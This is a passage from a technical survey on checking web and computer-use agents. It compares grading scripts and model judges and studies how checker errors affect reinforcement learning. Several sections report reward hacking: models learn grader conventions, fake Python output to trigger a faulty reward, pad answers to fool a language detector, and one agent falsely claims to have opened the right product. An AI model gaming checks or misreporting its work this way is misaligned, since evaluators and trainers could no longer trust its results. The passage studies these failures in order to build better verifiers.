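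### Precision and recall on 1,302 trajectories

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) report the widest comparison of scripts and model judges. They ran agents built on four models on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, and six experts labeled the resulting 1,302 trajectories. A second expert relabeled one agent's WebArena trajectories and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them. The researchers then compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own scripts and of 12 model judges.

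Precision is the share of passed episodes that were real successes. Recall is the share of successful episodes that the check passes, or $1-\beta$. The scripts had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every 100 real successes, the scripts passed 56 and also passed 11 failed episodes, while the judge passed 83 and also passed 36 failed episodes. They made a similar number of wrong verdicts, 55 for the scripts and 53 for the judge, but the scripts' score would be a third too low and the judge's almost a fifth too high.

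Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The experts labeled 356 of the 1,302 trajectories (27%) as successes. If that share also holds for the test tasks behind these figures, the false positive rate was about 4% for the scripts and 14% for the judge. With the same error rates, if an agent succeeded only 5% of the time, precision would fall to 24% for the judge and 42% for the scripts. The judge still separates success from failure better overall, with a $J$ of 0.70 against 0.52 for the scripts.

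The totals hide large differences between benchmarks. The recall figures here come from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which reused the same trajectories:

| Benchmark | Script precision | Script recall | GPT-4o judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100.0% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% |
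| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 77.8% |

A model judge adds little to WorkArena's scripts, most of which check short tasks with explicit instructions. It helps much more on AssistantBench's open-web questions, but that finding is based on only 33 tasks.

One WebArena script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing the name. The GPT-4o judge passed an agent that put a box of cereal in the cart when the user had asked it to buy one. A query for the order would have caught this error. In another episode, the agent opened the wrong product and wrote in its reasoning that it was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshots, accepted this claim.

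Replacing the scripts with the judge wouldn't have fixed the ranking on WebArena. The experts found that the GPT-4o agent completed more tasks than the Qwen2.5-VL agent (42.3% against 33.3%). The scripts put Qwen ahead, 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the judge, 52.6% to 50.0%.

The scripts' true recall is probably higher than 55.9%. The recheck overturned eight of 30 success labels, which suggests that the scripts were right to fail some of the episodes labeled as successes. If the same share of all the success labels were wrong, and the scripts had rejected all of those episodes, their recall would be 76%. A newer audit also found fewer misses in Gan and colleagues' four runs on WebArena-Lite, where the script missed 16 to 25% of the successes, assuming that all its passes were right.

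### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* presents a stricter judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points, from the instruction alone and only then looks at the trajectory. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. The design follows four principles:

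- Criteria should be specific and shouldn't overlap. One early rubric, for finding a concert and songs by its performers, also demanded ticket prices and links that the user hadn't asked for. It failed an agent that had done the task.
- Process and outcome get separate scores. If a login wall stops an agent that did everything right, the process score can be full, but the outcome is a failure because the user got nothing.
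- The process score should reflect only what the agent could control. A sold-out product costs no points, but giving up after one attempt does.
- The judge should consider every screenshot without reading them all at once. It rates each one's relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones.

The developers compared it with two older judges on two sets of human-labeled trajectories. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the final answer. WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?*, selects key screenshots and reads the list of actions.

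| Judge | Model | False positive rate, 140 trajectories | False negative rate, 140 trajectories | False positive rate, 106 trajectories | False negative rate, 106 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

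The developers report that the Universal Verifier cuts the false positive rate from over 30% to between 1% and 8%. Part of that drop comes from using a newer model. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge's false positive rate on the larger set was already 7%, but it marked more than half of the successful runs as failures. The Universal Verifier also avoids most wrong passes and rejects fewer successful runs, though still almost a third. The 8% figure is the better guide to new data because the developers refined the design on the set of 140.

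They measure agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On the set of 106, the verifier's kappa with people was 0.58, about the same as two people's with each other (0.53 to 0.57). But those people had seen the verifier's verdict and reasoning before giving their final labels. Against the labels they gave beforehand, its kappa was 0.39 and it missed 62% of the successes.

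Annotators changed 34 labels after seeing the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were corrections. For example, one annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the filters were right, but had overlooked a cheaper car in the results. The experiment can't show how many of the other changes were corrections and how many were deference to the verifier.

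All this takes many model calls, 65 for a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots, and repeated runs with identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. A script costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. But an expert built the Universal Verifier in about three weeks, which is enough time to write about 60 scripted checks at the rate OSWorld reported, two hours per task.

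Developers can reduce the cost of running a model judge by training a small one to imitate a large one. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a project that trains agents on live websites, trained a small judge on 12,500 episodes labeled by GPT-4.1. Agents trained with the small judge averaged 68.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for agents trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The two judges agreed on 89.8% of 500 other episodes, but measuring agreement doesn't reveal mistakes that both make.

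### Looking for evidence after the episode

A judge that gets only screenshots can't check anything the agent didn't display. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) uses a judge as the reward and shows it only the final screenshot. Unfinished work, such as an unsaved spreadsheet, can look finished in that screenshot.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model judge gather more evidence after the episode. The judge writes three to five criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then operates the application to settle the unresolved ones, in at most two rounds of 15 steps. In one task, the agent had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console. The judge directed the probe to the Tools and Options menus, and the probe found the setting in two steps. When a different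 judge named the setting but not its location, the probe failed after nine steps.

The judge learns when to probe from its own reward. A correct verdict earns 1 without probing and 0.7 with it, while a wrong one costs 0.7 without probing and 0.3 with it. If the judge has a probability $p$ of being right from the screenshots and $p'$ after probing, the expected rewards are

$$1.7p - 0.7 \quad \text{without probing}, \qquad p' - 0.3 \quad \text{with probing}.$$

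If probing would settle the matter for certain, it pays whenever $p$ is below about 82%.

On 414 OSWorld trajectories, the trained judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts 74.1% of the time without probing the application and 82.0% with probing. An untrained GPT-5.4 judge with the same probe reached 81.9%, so access to the application mattered more there than training. Training helped more on phone tasks (77.5% against 64.0%). On WebArena Verified, the trained judge reached only 62.8%. The comparison treats the scripts as correct, so it can't show that the judge is better than a script, and some disagreements may be the scripts' mistakes.

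Wang and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts to train an agent. Out of 280 OSWorld tasks, the number it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 123 (43.9%) to 132 (47.1%). With a screenshot-only judge as the reward, it solved 127. On tasks that span several applications, which were not in the training set, it went from 13 to 17 of 74. These gains are small, and Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on OSWorld's own scripts for comparison. Sahu and Pandey (2026) found in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* that repeated training runs of a computer-use agent can differ widely, which is a reason for caution about differences of four or five tasks.

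### Consulting a judge only after a failure

Scripts err mostly by failing correct work, so a natural compromise is to have a model review only the failed episodes. *TinyV* (2025) does this for mathematics answers, using a small model that runs only when a rule-based check marks an answer wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) addresses a similar problem, and found that rule-based checks recognized only 86% of correct mathematics answers on average.

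Let $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ be the script's error rates, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ the judge's error rates on the episodes that the script failed. The combination has

$$\alpha = \alpha_s + (1-\alpha_s)\alpha_j, \qquad \beta = \beta_s\beta_j.$$

The false negative rate can only fall, and the false positive rate can only rise. The table applies this to the AgentRewardBench figures, assuming that the script and the judge err independently. It also includes the reverse design, in which the judge reviews only passes, as on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard:

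| Design | Successes missed, per 100 | Failures passed, per 100 successes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 44 | 11 | 84% |
| Judge alone | 17 | 36 | 70% |
| Judge reviews the script's failures | 7 | 45 | 67% |
| Judge reviews the script's passes | 54 | 1 | 97% |

Real errors won't be independent, since an almost finished task may mislead both the scripts and the judge. Still, the table shows why a lenient judge is a poor fallback. Using the judge only on episodes the scripts fail also saves few judge calls when the agent is weak, because the scripts failed about 82% of these episodes.

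A judge used as a fallback can also overturn a failure that the script correctly reported. If a query finds no order for the cereal, a judge reading screenshots shouldn't be able to pass the episode. Dividing the work by criterion is safer, with code deciding whether the order exists and the judge deciding whether a message is polite. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, uses a judge only where a rule doesn't apply or can't parse the output.

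The developer should test the criteria to see which ones automated checks can handle, rather than ask a model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that every model it tested overestimated what a verifier could check. The study covered only 73 criteria from one credit agent, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

### Matching the check to the task

These studies favor scripts for tasks that end in a definite record, file or setting. A script can read state that screenshots don't show, and an agent's claim to have finished doesn't affect the script's result. The studies favor model judges for research on the open web, where the script's author can't list every acceptable answer, and for live sites whose data the developer can't access.

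Judges can also detect constraints that an agent breaks along the way. The Universal Verifier flagged an agent that added a coolant sensor to the cart when the user had only asked to compare shipping options. But judges vary a lot in how well they do this. When Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge to flag side effects, only about 7% of its flags were right. If a forbidden change would appear in a database, comparing the database before and after the task is more dependable.

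### Auditing the judge

A model judge needs the same audit as a script, with human labels for both passes and failures, because it can wrongly pass a case or wrongly fail one. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, compared a judge with people on 207 cases. The judge reported violations in 77% of the cases, while people reported them in 20%. If the judge had been used as a pass-or-fail check, it would have failed 121 of the 165 cases that people considered compliant.

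The audit should report false positive and false negative rates as well as overall agreement. *StructAgent* (2026) tested its judge on 150 labeled examples and found 7 wrong passes and 14 wrong failures, which it reports as shares of all 150 examples (4.7% and 9.3%). If half of the examples were successes, the false positive rate would be 9% (7 of 75) and the false negative rate 19% (14 of 75).

A judge's error rates in one setting may not hold in another. Sumyk and Kosovan measured their judge separately on macOS, Windows and Linux because its errors differed between them. Changing the underlying model also affects error rates, as it did for Gaia2's verifier. On WebArena trajectories, WebJudge had a recall of 82.4% with GPT-4o and 58.0% with o4-mini.

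A judge that helped train an agent shouldn't be the only means of grading it. Sahu and Pandey used one judge to select training examples, supply the corrected actions and define the measure of improvement. They acknowledge that this measure shows only whether the agent learned the judge's verdicts. For the final test, they used a check that reads the database, not the transcript. On a LinkedIn task, the trained agent passed that check in 8 of 20 attempts, and the original agent passed in none of 15.

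## Training an agent on the check

*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used WebArena's grading scripts as the reward for training two small open models. Each model first learns to imitate recorded demonstrations, a step called behavior cloning. The demonstrations come from *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which used scripts to solve about 40 kinds of practice task and recorded 1,186 successful runs. The model then attempts tasks itself and learns from the grading scripts' verdicts.

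### One training step

1. The training program picks a task and opens several browsers on the same starting page, each with its own cookies.
2. The current policy works in each browser separately. At every turn it reads the page's HTML, writes a short piece of reasoning and issues one action. Its output is partly random, so the attempts diverge. To save memory, the program keeps all earlier actions but only the newest page.
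3. When the agent exits or runs out of steps, WebArena's script for the task returns 1 or 0.
4. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. It updates the model to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Step 4 is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ receives the advantage

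$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. The same $A_i$ applies to every token, or piece of text, that the model wrote in that attempt. If an agent makes nine good moves and one bad one and then fails, the update makes all ten less likely. The good moves recover only if they also turn up in attempts that pass.

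To keep a single update from going too far, the algorithm maximizes the following quantity for each token:

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_i\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip limits $\rho$ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Raising the probability of a token from a good attempt by more than 20% therefore doesn't increase the objective any further. WebAgent-R1 also averages over the actions in each attempt, which gives each action in a long attempt less weight. *OpenWebRL* omits this averaging because it would weaken learning on tasks that need many steps.

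### A group of eight attempts

Group sizes vary. OpenWebRL uses five attempts per task, while Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, use twelve. With eight attempts, of which $k$ pass, the formula gives each pass an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$ and each fail an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(8-k)}$:

| What happened | Passes | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight failed, but the check passed one | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
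| Four succeeded and four failed, with correct verdicts | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| All eight succeeded, but the check failed one | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| All eight got the same verdict | 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

(Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which changes 2.65 to 2.47 and 0.38 to 0.35.)

In the first and third rows, a correct check would have given all eight attempts the same verdict, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. The whole update therefore comes from one wrong verdict, and it is large for that attempt because the formula gives the most weight to whichever verdict is rare.

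Such groups can be common. With the error rates from the earlier example ($\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.15$) and independent errors, 15% of groups with eight failures would contain at least one wrong pass, and 73% of groups with eight successes would contain at least one wrong failure.

Real errors are often systematic, and their effect depends on the pattern. If a check rejects all correct work on a task, every attempt gets 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task. Errors that depend on the answer's wording do more harm. If an exact-match check rejects one of eight correct answers because it is a full sentence, the update makes the agent less likely to write that sentence and to take the correct steps that led to it.

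Some methods don't penalize failures. *WebGym* (2026) trains only on attempts that passed, so attempts that the check wrongly failed are left out. This is safer when a check has many false negatives, but it can produce a weaker agent. When *OpenWebRL* compared this approach with GRPO from the same starting model, success on test tasks eventually fell below 30% without GRPO and rose above 50% with it.

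Groups in which every attempt gets the same verdict waste computing time, so OpenWebRL discards them and continues until it has 48 useful groups. Such groups are also why behavior cloning matters. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B started with a 6.1% success rate and got slightly worse during training, which Wei and colleagues attribute to malformed actions that rarely earned a reward. If every task were equally hard, a model with that success rate would fail all eight attempts in 60% of groups.

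### What WebAgent-R1 gained

Wei and colleagues trained on 647 WebArena tasks and tested on the other 165, a subset known as WebArena-Lite. These were the success rates:

| Model | Prompted only | After behavior cloning | After training on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

In the Llama row, the model trained on the check scores 24 points higher than behavior cloning. But according to an appendix, Wei and colleagues started Llama's training from the published model of an earlier project, WebRL, rather than from the behavior-cloned model. WebRL scores 42.4% in their own comparison. If they started from WebRL's final model, their training added 2.4 points, or four tasks, which could easily be chance.

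The Qwen result is better evidence because that model did start from behavior cloning. Its score rose from 33 tasks to 56. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain is about 4 to 23 percentage points. The gain was uneven across sites. The code-hosting site GitLab and the shop's administration pages account for 20 of the 23 extra tasks, while the forum score fell from eight tasks to five.

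Later agents have scored higher. Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then trained them with GRPO. On the 110 test tasks from three of the sites, their 30-billion-parameter model reached 61.8%, compared with 51.8% for WebAgent-R1's Llama. Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised the score from 35.5% to 58.2%. The API-based agent Baya reached 77.8%, but on different tasks and with different grading.

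Reinforcement learning has added more on live websites. *OpenWebRL* used rewards from a model judge to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 47.0% after imitation learning to 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites.

### WebRL's trained reward model

WebRL, also from 2025, uses GPT-4 to keep creating new practice tasks from the agent's earlier attempts. These tasks come without grading scripts, so WebRL trains a separate model to decide whether an attempt succeeded. The supply of practice tasks is therefore unlimited, while WebAgent-R1 can use only the 647 tasks that already have checks.

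In return, WebAgent-R1 doesn't need to train a reward model or check its accuracy. That accuracy matters a lot. When *OpenWebRL* used an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the training reward rose higher, but success on the test tasks was much lower.

The scores of 42.4% for WebRL and 44.8% for WebAgent-R1 don't establish which kind of reward is better. WebAgent-R1 was built on the WebRL agent, so it had already benefited from WebRL's reward model. The training algorithms also differ, because WebRL reuses attempts by older versions of the agent while WebAgent-R1 uses only attempts by the current version.

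### How similar the test tasks are to the training tasks

WebAgent-R1's test tasks use the same five websites and the same kinds of check as its training tasks, and many share a template with a training task. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) reports that WebArena's 812 tasks were made by filling in 241 templates. One template might produce both "What is the top-1 best-selling product in 2022" and the same question about the top three in 2023. An agent trained on one of these has already learned where to find the report that answers the other.

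Each of the 165 test tasks in WebArena-Lite has a different template, but a test task can still share a template with a training task. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) found that 117 of the 165 (71%) shared a template with its own training tasks. The overlap for WebAgent-R1 is probably similar, but its training set may not be identical, and the 2025 paper counts 190 templates instead of 241.

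Wei and colleagues don't report separate scores for familiar and new templates. *MAG* (2026) reports them for another agent trained with GRPO, using a different split of WebArena. In that split, 159 of the 174 test tasks share a template with a training task. The trained agent solved 13.8% of those 159 tasks but only one of the 15 with new templates, the same number as before GRPO. GPT-5.5 solved seven of the 15 without any training on the benchmark, so the new templates weren't unusually hard.

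This fits the idea that the agent learned particular types of task, but 15 tasks are too few to establish it. An agent with a true success rate of 13.8% would solve at most one of 15 tasks about 37% of the time. The paper also says the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

Researchers can prevent overlap between training and test tasks when they split the data. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) divides VisualWebArena tasks by template within each site, so that no template appears in both training and testing. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) trains on 24 WorkArena task types and tests on seven others.

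Testing an agent on new templates can still keep it on familiar sites. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested 13 phone agents on tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark on which several of them had been tuned, and then moved the same templates to other apps of the same kind. The average success rate fell from 46.0% to 32.7%. On newly written templates, changing the app lowered the rate by almost the same amount, from 45.2% to 31.4%. The drop may occur because the new apps are harder to use, but a test that holds out only templates would not reveal it. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) reports that another phone benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, tests new instances, new templates and new apps separately.

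### Learning the task or learning the grader

Even a new template on a new site may use the same kind of check as the training tasks. An agent trained on WebArena's scripts can raise its score without getting better at finding information, by learning to answer with a bare name, to stop on the right page, or to say "N/A" when a search finds nothing.

Suppose an agent really completes 30% of the tasks before training and 33% after it. At first its answers are wordy, and the check wrongly fails 25% of its successes. Training teaches it the expected format, and the check then wrongly fails only 5%. If the check never passes a failed attempt, the score rises from 22.5% to 31.4%, a gain of almost nine points, although the agent improved by three. Applying the same correction for checker errors to both scores would not fix this, because training has changed the false negative rate.

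Gan and colleagues note that researchers often measure training gains with the same automatic signals they used during development. Their audit gives a rough idea of how much a grader's conventions could affect scores. WebArena-Lite's script passed GPT-5.5 on 51 tasks, even though the agent had access to written guidance for most of them. WebAgent-R1's much smaller Llama had passed 74. Human review raised GPT-5.5's total to 63, closing about half the gap. The two agents had different prompts and step limits, and a fair comparison would need the same review of the Llama agent's episodes.

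The following tests would help to separate the explanations for a gain:

| Test, before and after training | What could explain a gain |
|---|---|
| New tasks from familiar templates, same grader | Knowledge of the template or the site, the grader's conventions, or general skill |
| New templates on the same sites, same grader | Knowledge of the site, the grader's conventions, or general skill |
| New sites, same kind of grader | The grader's conventions or general skill |
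| New templates on new sites, with a second grader | Mostly general skill |

Researchers can also regrade the saved episodes with a different grader, which requires no new tasks. If most of the gain disappears, the agent probably learned to satisfy the original grader.

WebArena Verified is an obvious candidate, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it to test web agents. But it requires structured answers, so an agent that has learned to reply with a bare name might fail only because of the format. Human reviewers avoid this problem if they don't know which episodes came from the trained model.

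WebArena-Lite's checks already differ a little from the training checks, because its developers corrected 39 of the 165 test tasks. Many of the corrections replaced an exact match with must-include or a comparison by a language model. The check for the question about cancellations, for example, now accepts a full sentence. The new check can't show whether an agent has learned to give bare names, because must-include accepts those too. A useful second grader has to accept more correct work and also reject some of the incorrect work that the first one accepts.

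OpenWebRL's 20-point gain on Online-Mind2Web is more convincing in this respect. The developers removed training tasks that overlapped with the test, and the benchmark used o4-mini as its judge, while GPT-4.1 supplied the training reward. Both judges are OpenAI models, however, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

### Keeping parallel attempts apart

A group of eight attempts at one task needs eight separate copies of the website, or the attempts can affect each other's results. In the forum task, WebArena's check opens the latest post. If eight agents share one forum and the checks run after they all finish, every check opens the same post, and all eight attempts pass or fail based on whether that post is correct.

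WebAgent-R1 gives each attempt its own browser, but Lu and colleagues point out that it lets several agents share a web server, which can cause interference and unstable training. Wei and colleagues don't describe resetting the sites between attempts. They present changes that carry over from one task to another as something an agent should learn to handle. In their example, an agent logs out in one task and has to edit the user's profile in the next. That may be useful practice, but the second task then starts from a state that its author didn't intend.

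The obstacles to separate copies are disk space and startup time. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a standard copy of WebArena's shop occupies 6.78 GiB and takes about nine seconds to start. Their system stores only the parts of the disk that an agent changes, which reduces these figures to 28 MiB and 1.8 seconds. More than 200 copies can run on one machine.

An easier solution is to leave out tasks that change anything. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* does this for its parallel tests, which leaves 201 read-only tasks. But this removes tasks like placing orders and writing posts, for which a check on stored records works best.

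*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids real sites during practice by having a language model predict how each page will change. This prevents accidental purchases, but it also leaves no order for a script to find, so the reward has to come from a model's assessment.

### Time limits

Every attempt needs a step limit and a time limit. Running out of steps is usually the agent's fault, but running out of time may be the website's. *OpenWebRL* allows 30 seconds for the model's response, 45 seconds for a browser action (with two retries), and ten minutes for the whole attempt.

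The step limit also affects what an agent learns. OpenWebRL trained an agent with a limit of 15 steps and then 30, and the agent scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. A version limited to ten steps throughout scored 60.7%, probably because many of the tasks need more than ten.

A slow page can also mislead an agent that acts before the page has loaded. Lu and colleagues' system waits until the page has had no outstanding network requests for a short period, such as half a second, before showing it to the agent.

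### When the environment breaks

Suppose six of eight attempts succeed and the other two lose their connection. If the program scores the broken attempts as 0, they get an advantage of −1.73 each and the successful attempts get +0.58, so the model learns to avoid whatever it happened to be doing when the connection failed. If the program excludes the broken attempts, the remaining six have identical rewards and the group correctly produces no update.

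The program has to exclude the broken attempts before it calculates the group's average. If it only prevents them from changing the model, their scores of zero still lower the average, and the six successes still get +0.58.

This matters most on live sites. In a review of 100 failures by the trained OpenWebRL agent, 51 were classed as access or environment problems. The software records why each attempt ended and can remove attempts affected by infrastructure failures or a judge that timed out. But its reward rules also score attempts that end in an environment error as 0, so some of them may still count as failures. Discarding groups of attempts with identical verdicts helps when a site is down for every attempt in the group, but not when it fails for only some.

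Exclusion can also create bias. If an agent crashes a site by sending too many requests, dropping the episode removes the penalty. The decision to exclude an episode should therefore rest on evidence such as server logs, or on whether a scripted solution fails at the same time, and never on the agent's own report. The program can run replacement attempts to keep the group at its full size.

The same rule for excluding episodes should apply before and after training, and the number excluded should be reported each time. Otherwise, a score could rise only because fewer pages failed to load.

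## What checker errors do during training

A training run contains many thousands of verdicts, and the effect of the wrong ones depends on whether they average out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, as when a check occasionally times out whatever the agent did. It is systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on something in the attempt, such as its wording when a check rejects answers written as full sentences. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid many systematic errors, but it can't influence random ones.

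### Random errors and J

If errors are random, successful attempts pass with probability $1-\beta$ and failed ones with probability $\alpha$. Successful attempts therefore receive $J = 1-\alpha-\beta$ more reward on average than failed ones, the same quantity as in the score correction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the pass rate. In a large group, a success's average advantage exceeds a failure's by $J/\sigma$.

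Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to derive how the true success rate $p$ changes during training. They treat the policy as a choice between a good and a bad answer, controlled by one parameter $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected update to $z$ is proportional to $p(1-p)\,J/\sigma$, and a small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

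$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, the success rate rises toward 100%. If $J$ is zero, it drifts without a trend. If $J$ is negative, it falls toward zero. For the check in the earlier example ($\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.15$) and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, learning is about 81% as fast as with a perfect check.

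Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates during training, then measured accuracy on 594 other problems with unaltered tests. Each result is an average over five runs. The model's accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
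|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

In the last row, the check was only slightly worse than a coin toss, but after 1,410 training steps the model had lost almost everything it could do at the start.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because of the standard deviation, $\sigma$. If a check never passes wrong work, a weak model rarely passes, so $\sigma$ is small and each pass gets a large advantage. If a check passes 70% of wrong answers, most attempts get the same reward, so each pass gets a smaller advantage. The formula predicts that false negatives would do more harm than false positives for a model that already succeeds most of the time, but Rad and colleagues didn't test a model that strong.

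Their theory also predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning, and that any run with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs ended while the noisy ones were still behind. The prediction also fails in theory for the many training programs that penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point. There, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower $J$ means a lower final success rate however long training lasts.

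Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

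The GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench has a higher $J$ (0.70) than the benchmark's scripts (0.52), but that does not necessarily make it a better reward. The judge accepted an agent's claim to have opened the right product, and a policy can learn to make such claims.

Egashira and colleagues studied this type of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly. They added one faulty rule at a time to the perfect check, used the modified check as the reward, and tracked true accuracy separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems, respectively.

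| Fault in the check | Qwen accuracy after training | OLMo accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
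| Passes any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Under the "within 10%" and "Certainly" rules, accuracy rose and then plateaued well below that of the clean run. By about step 50, nearly every attempt passed under the "within 10%" rule, so the rewards no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones. The "python" rule caused a collapse.

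The two keywords had such different effects because only "python" changed how the models solved problems. The models simply put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise normal solution. For the "python" reward, they wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

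$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that attempt $i$ would get from a perfect check. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are better than average. They then trained one model for each of 51 short phrases, with a check that passed any answer containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

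| Rewarded phrase | Share of attempts containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

When the faulty reward favored phrases that correlated with good work, training plateaued. Rewarding "Reason step by", a common phrase that correlated with bad work, led the model to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also correlated with bad work, but it was rarer and faded from the model's answers before the reward could make it common.

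An error rate measured before training would not have revealed this, because a check could have a very low false positive rate at the start and still lead to collapse. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the check accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This check made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

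Whether a fault does harm also depends on the policy. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the rule had no effect on it. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it. The main pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Systematic false negatives did less damage but could teach models odd habits. When a check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic. A model can't work around a check that rejects all correct work on a task.

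### "Good enough" and "destructive"

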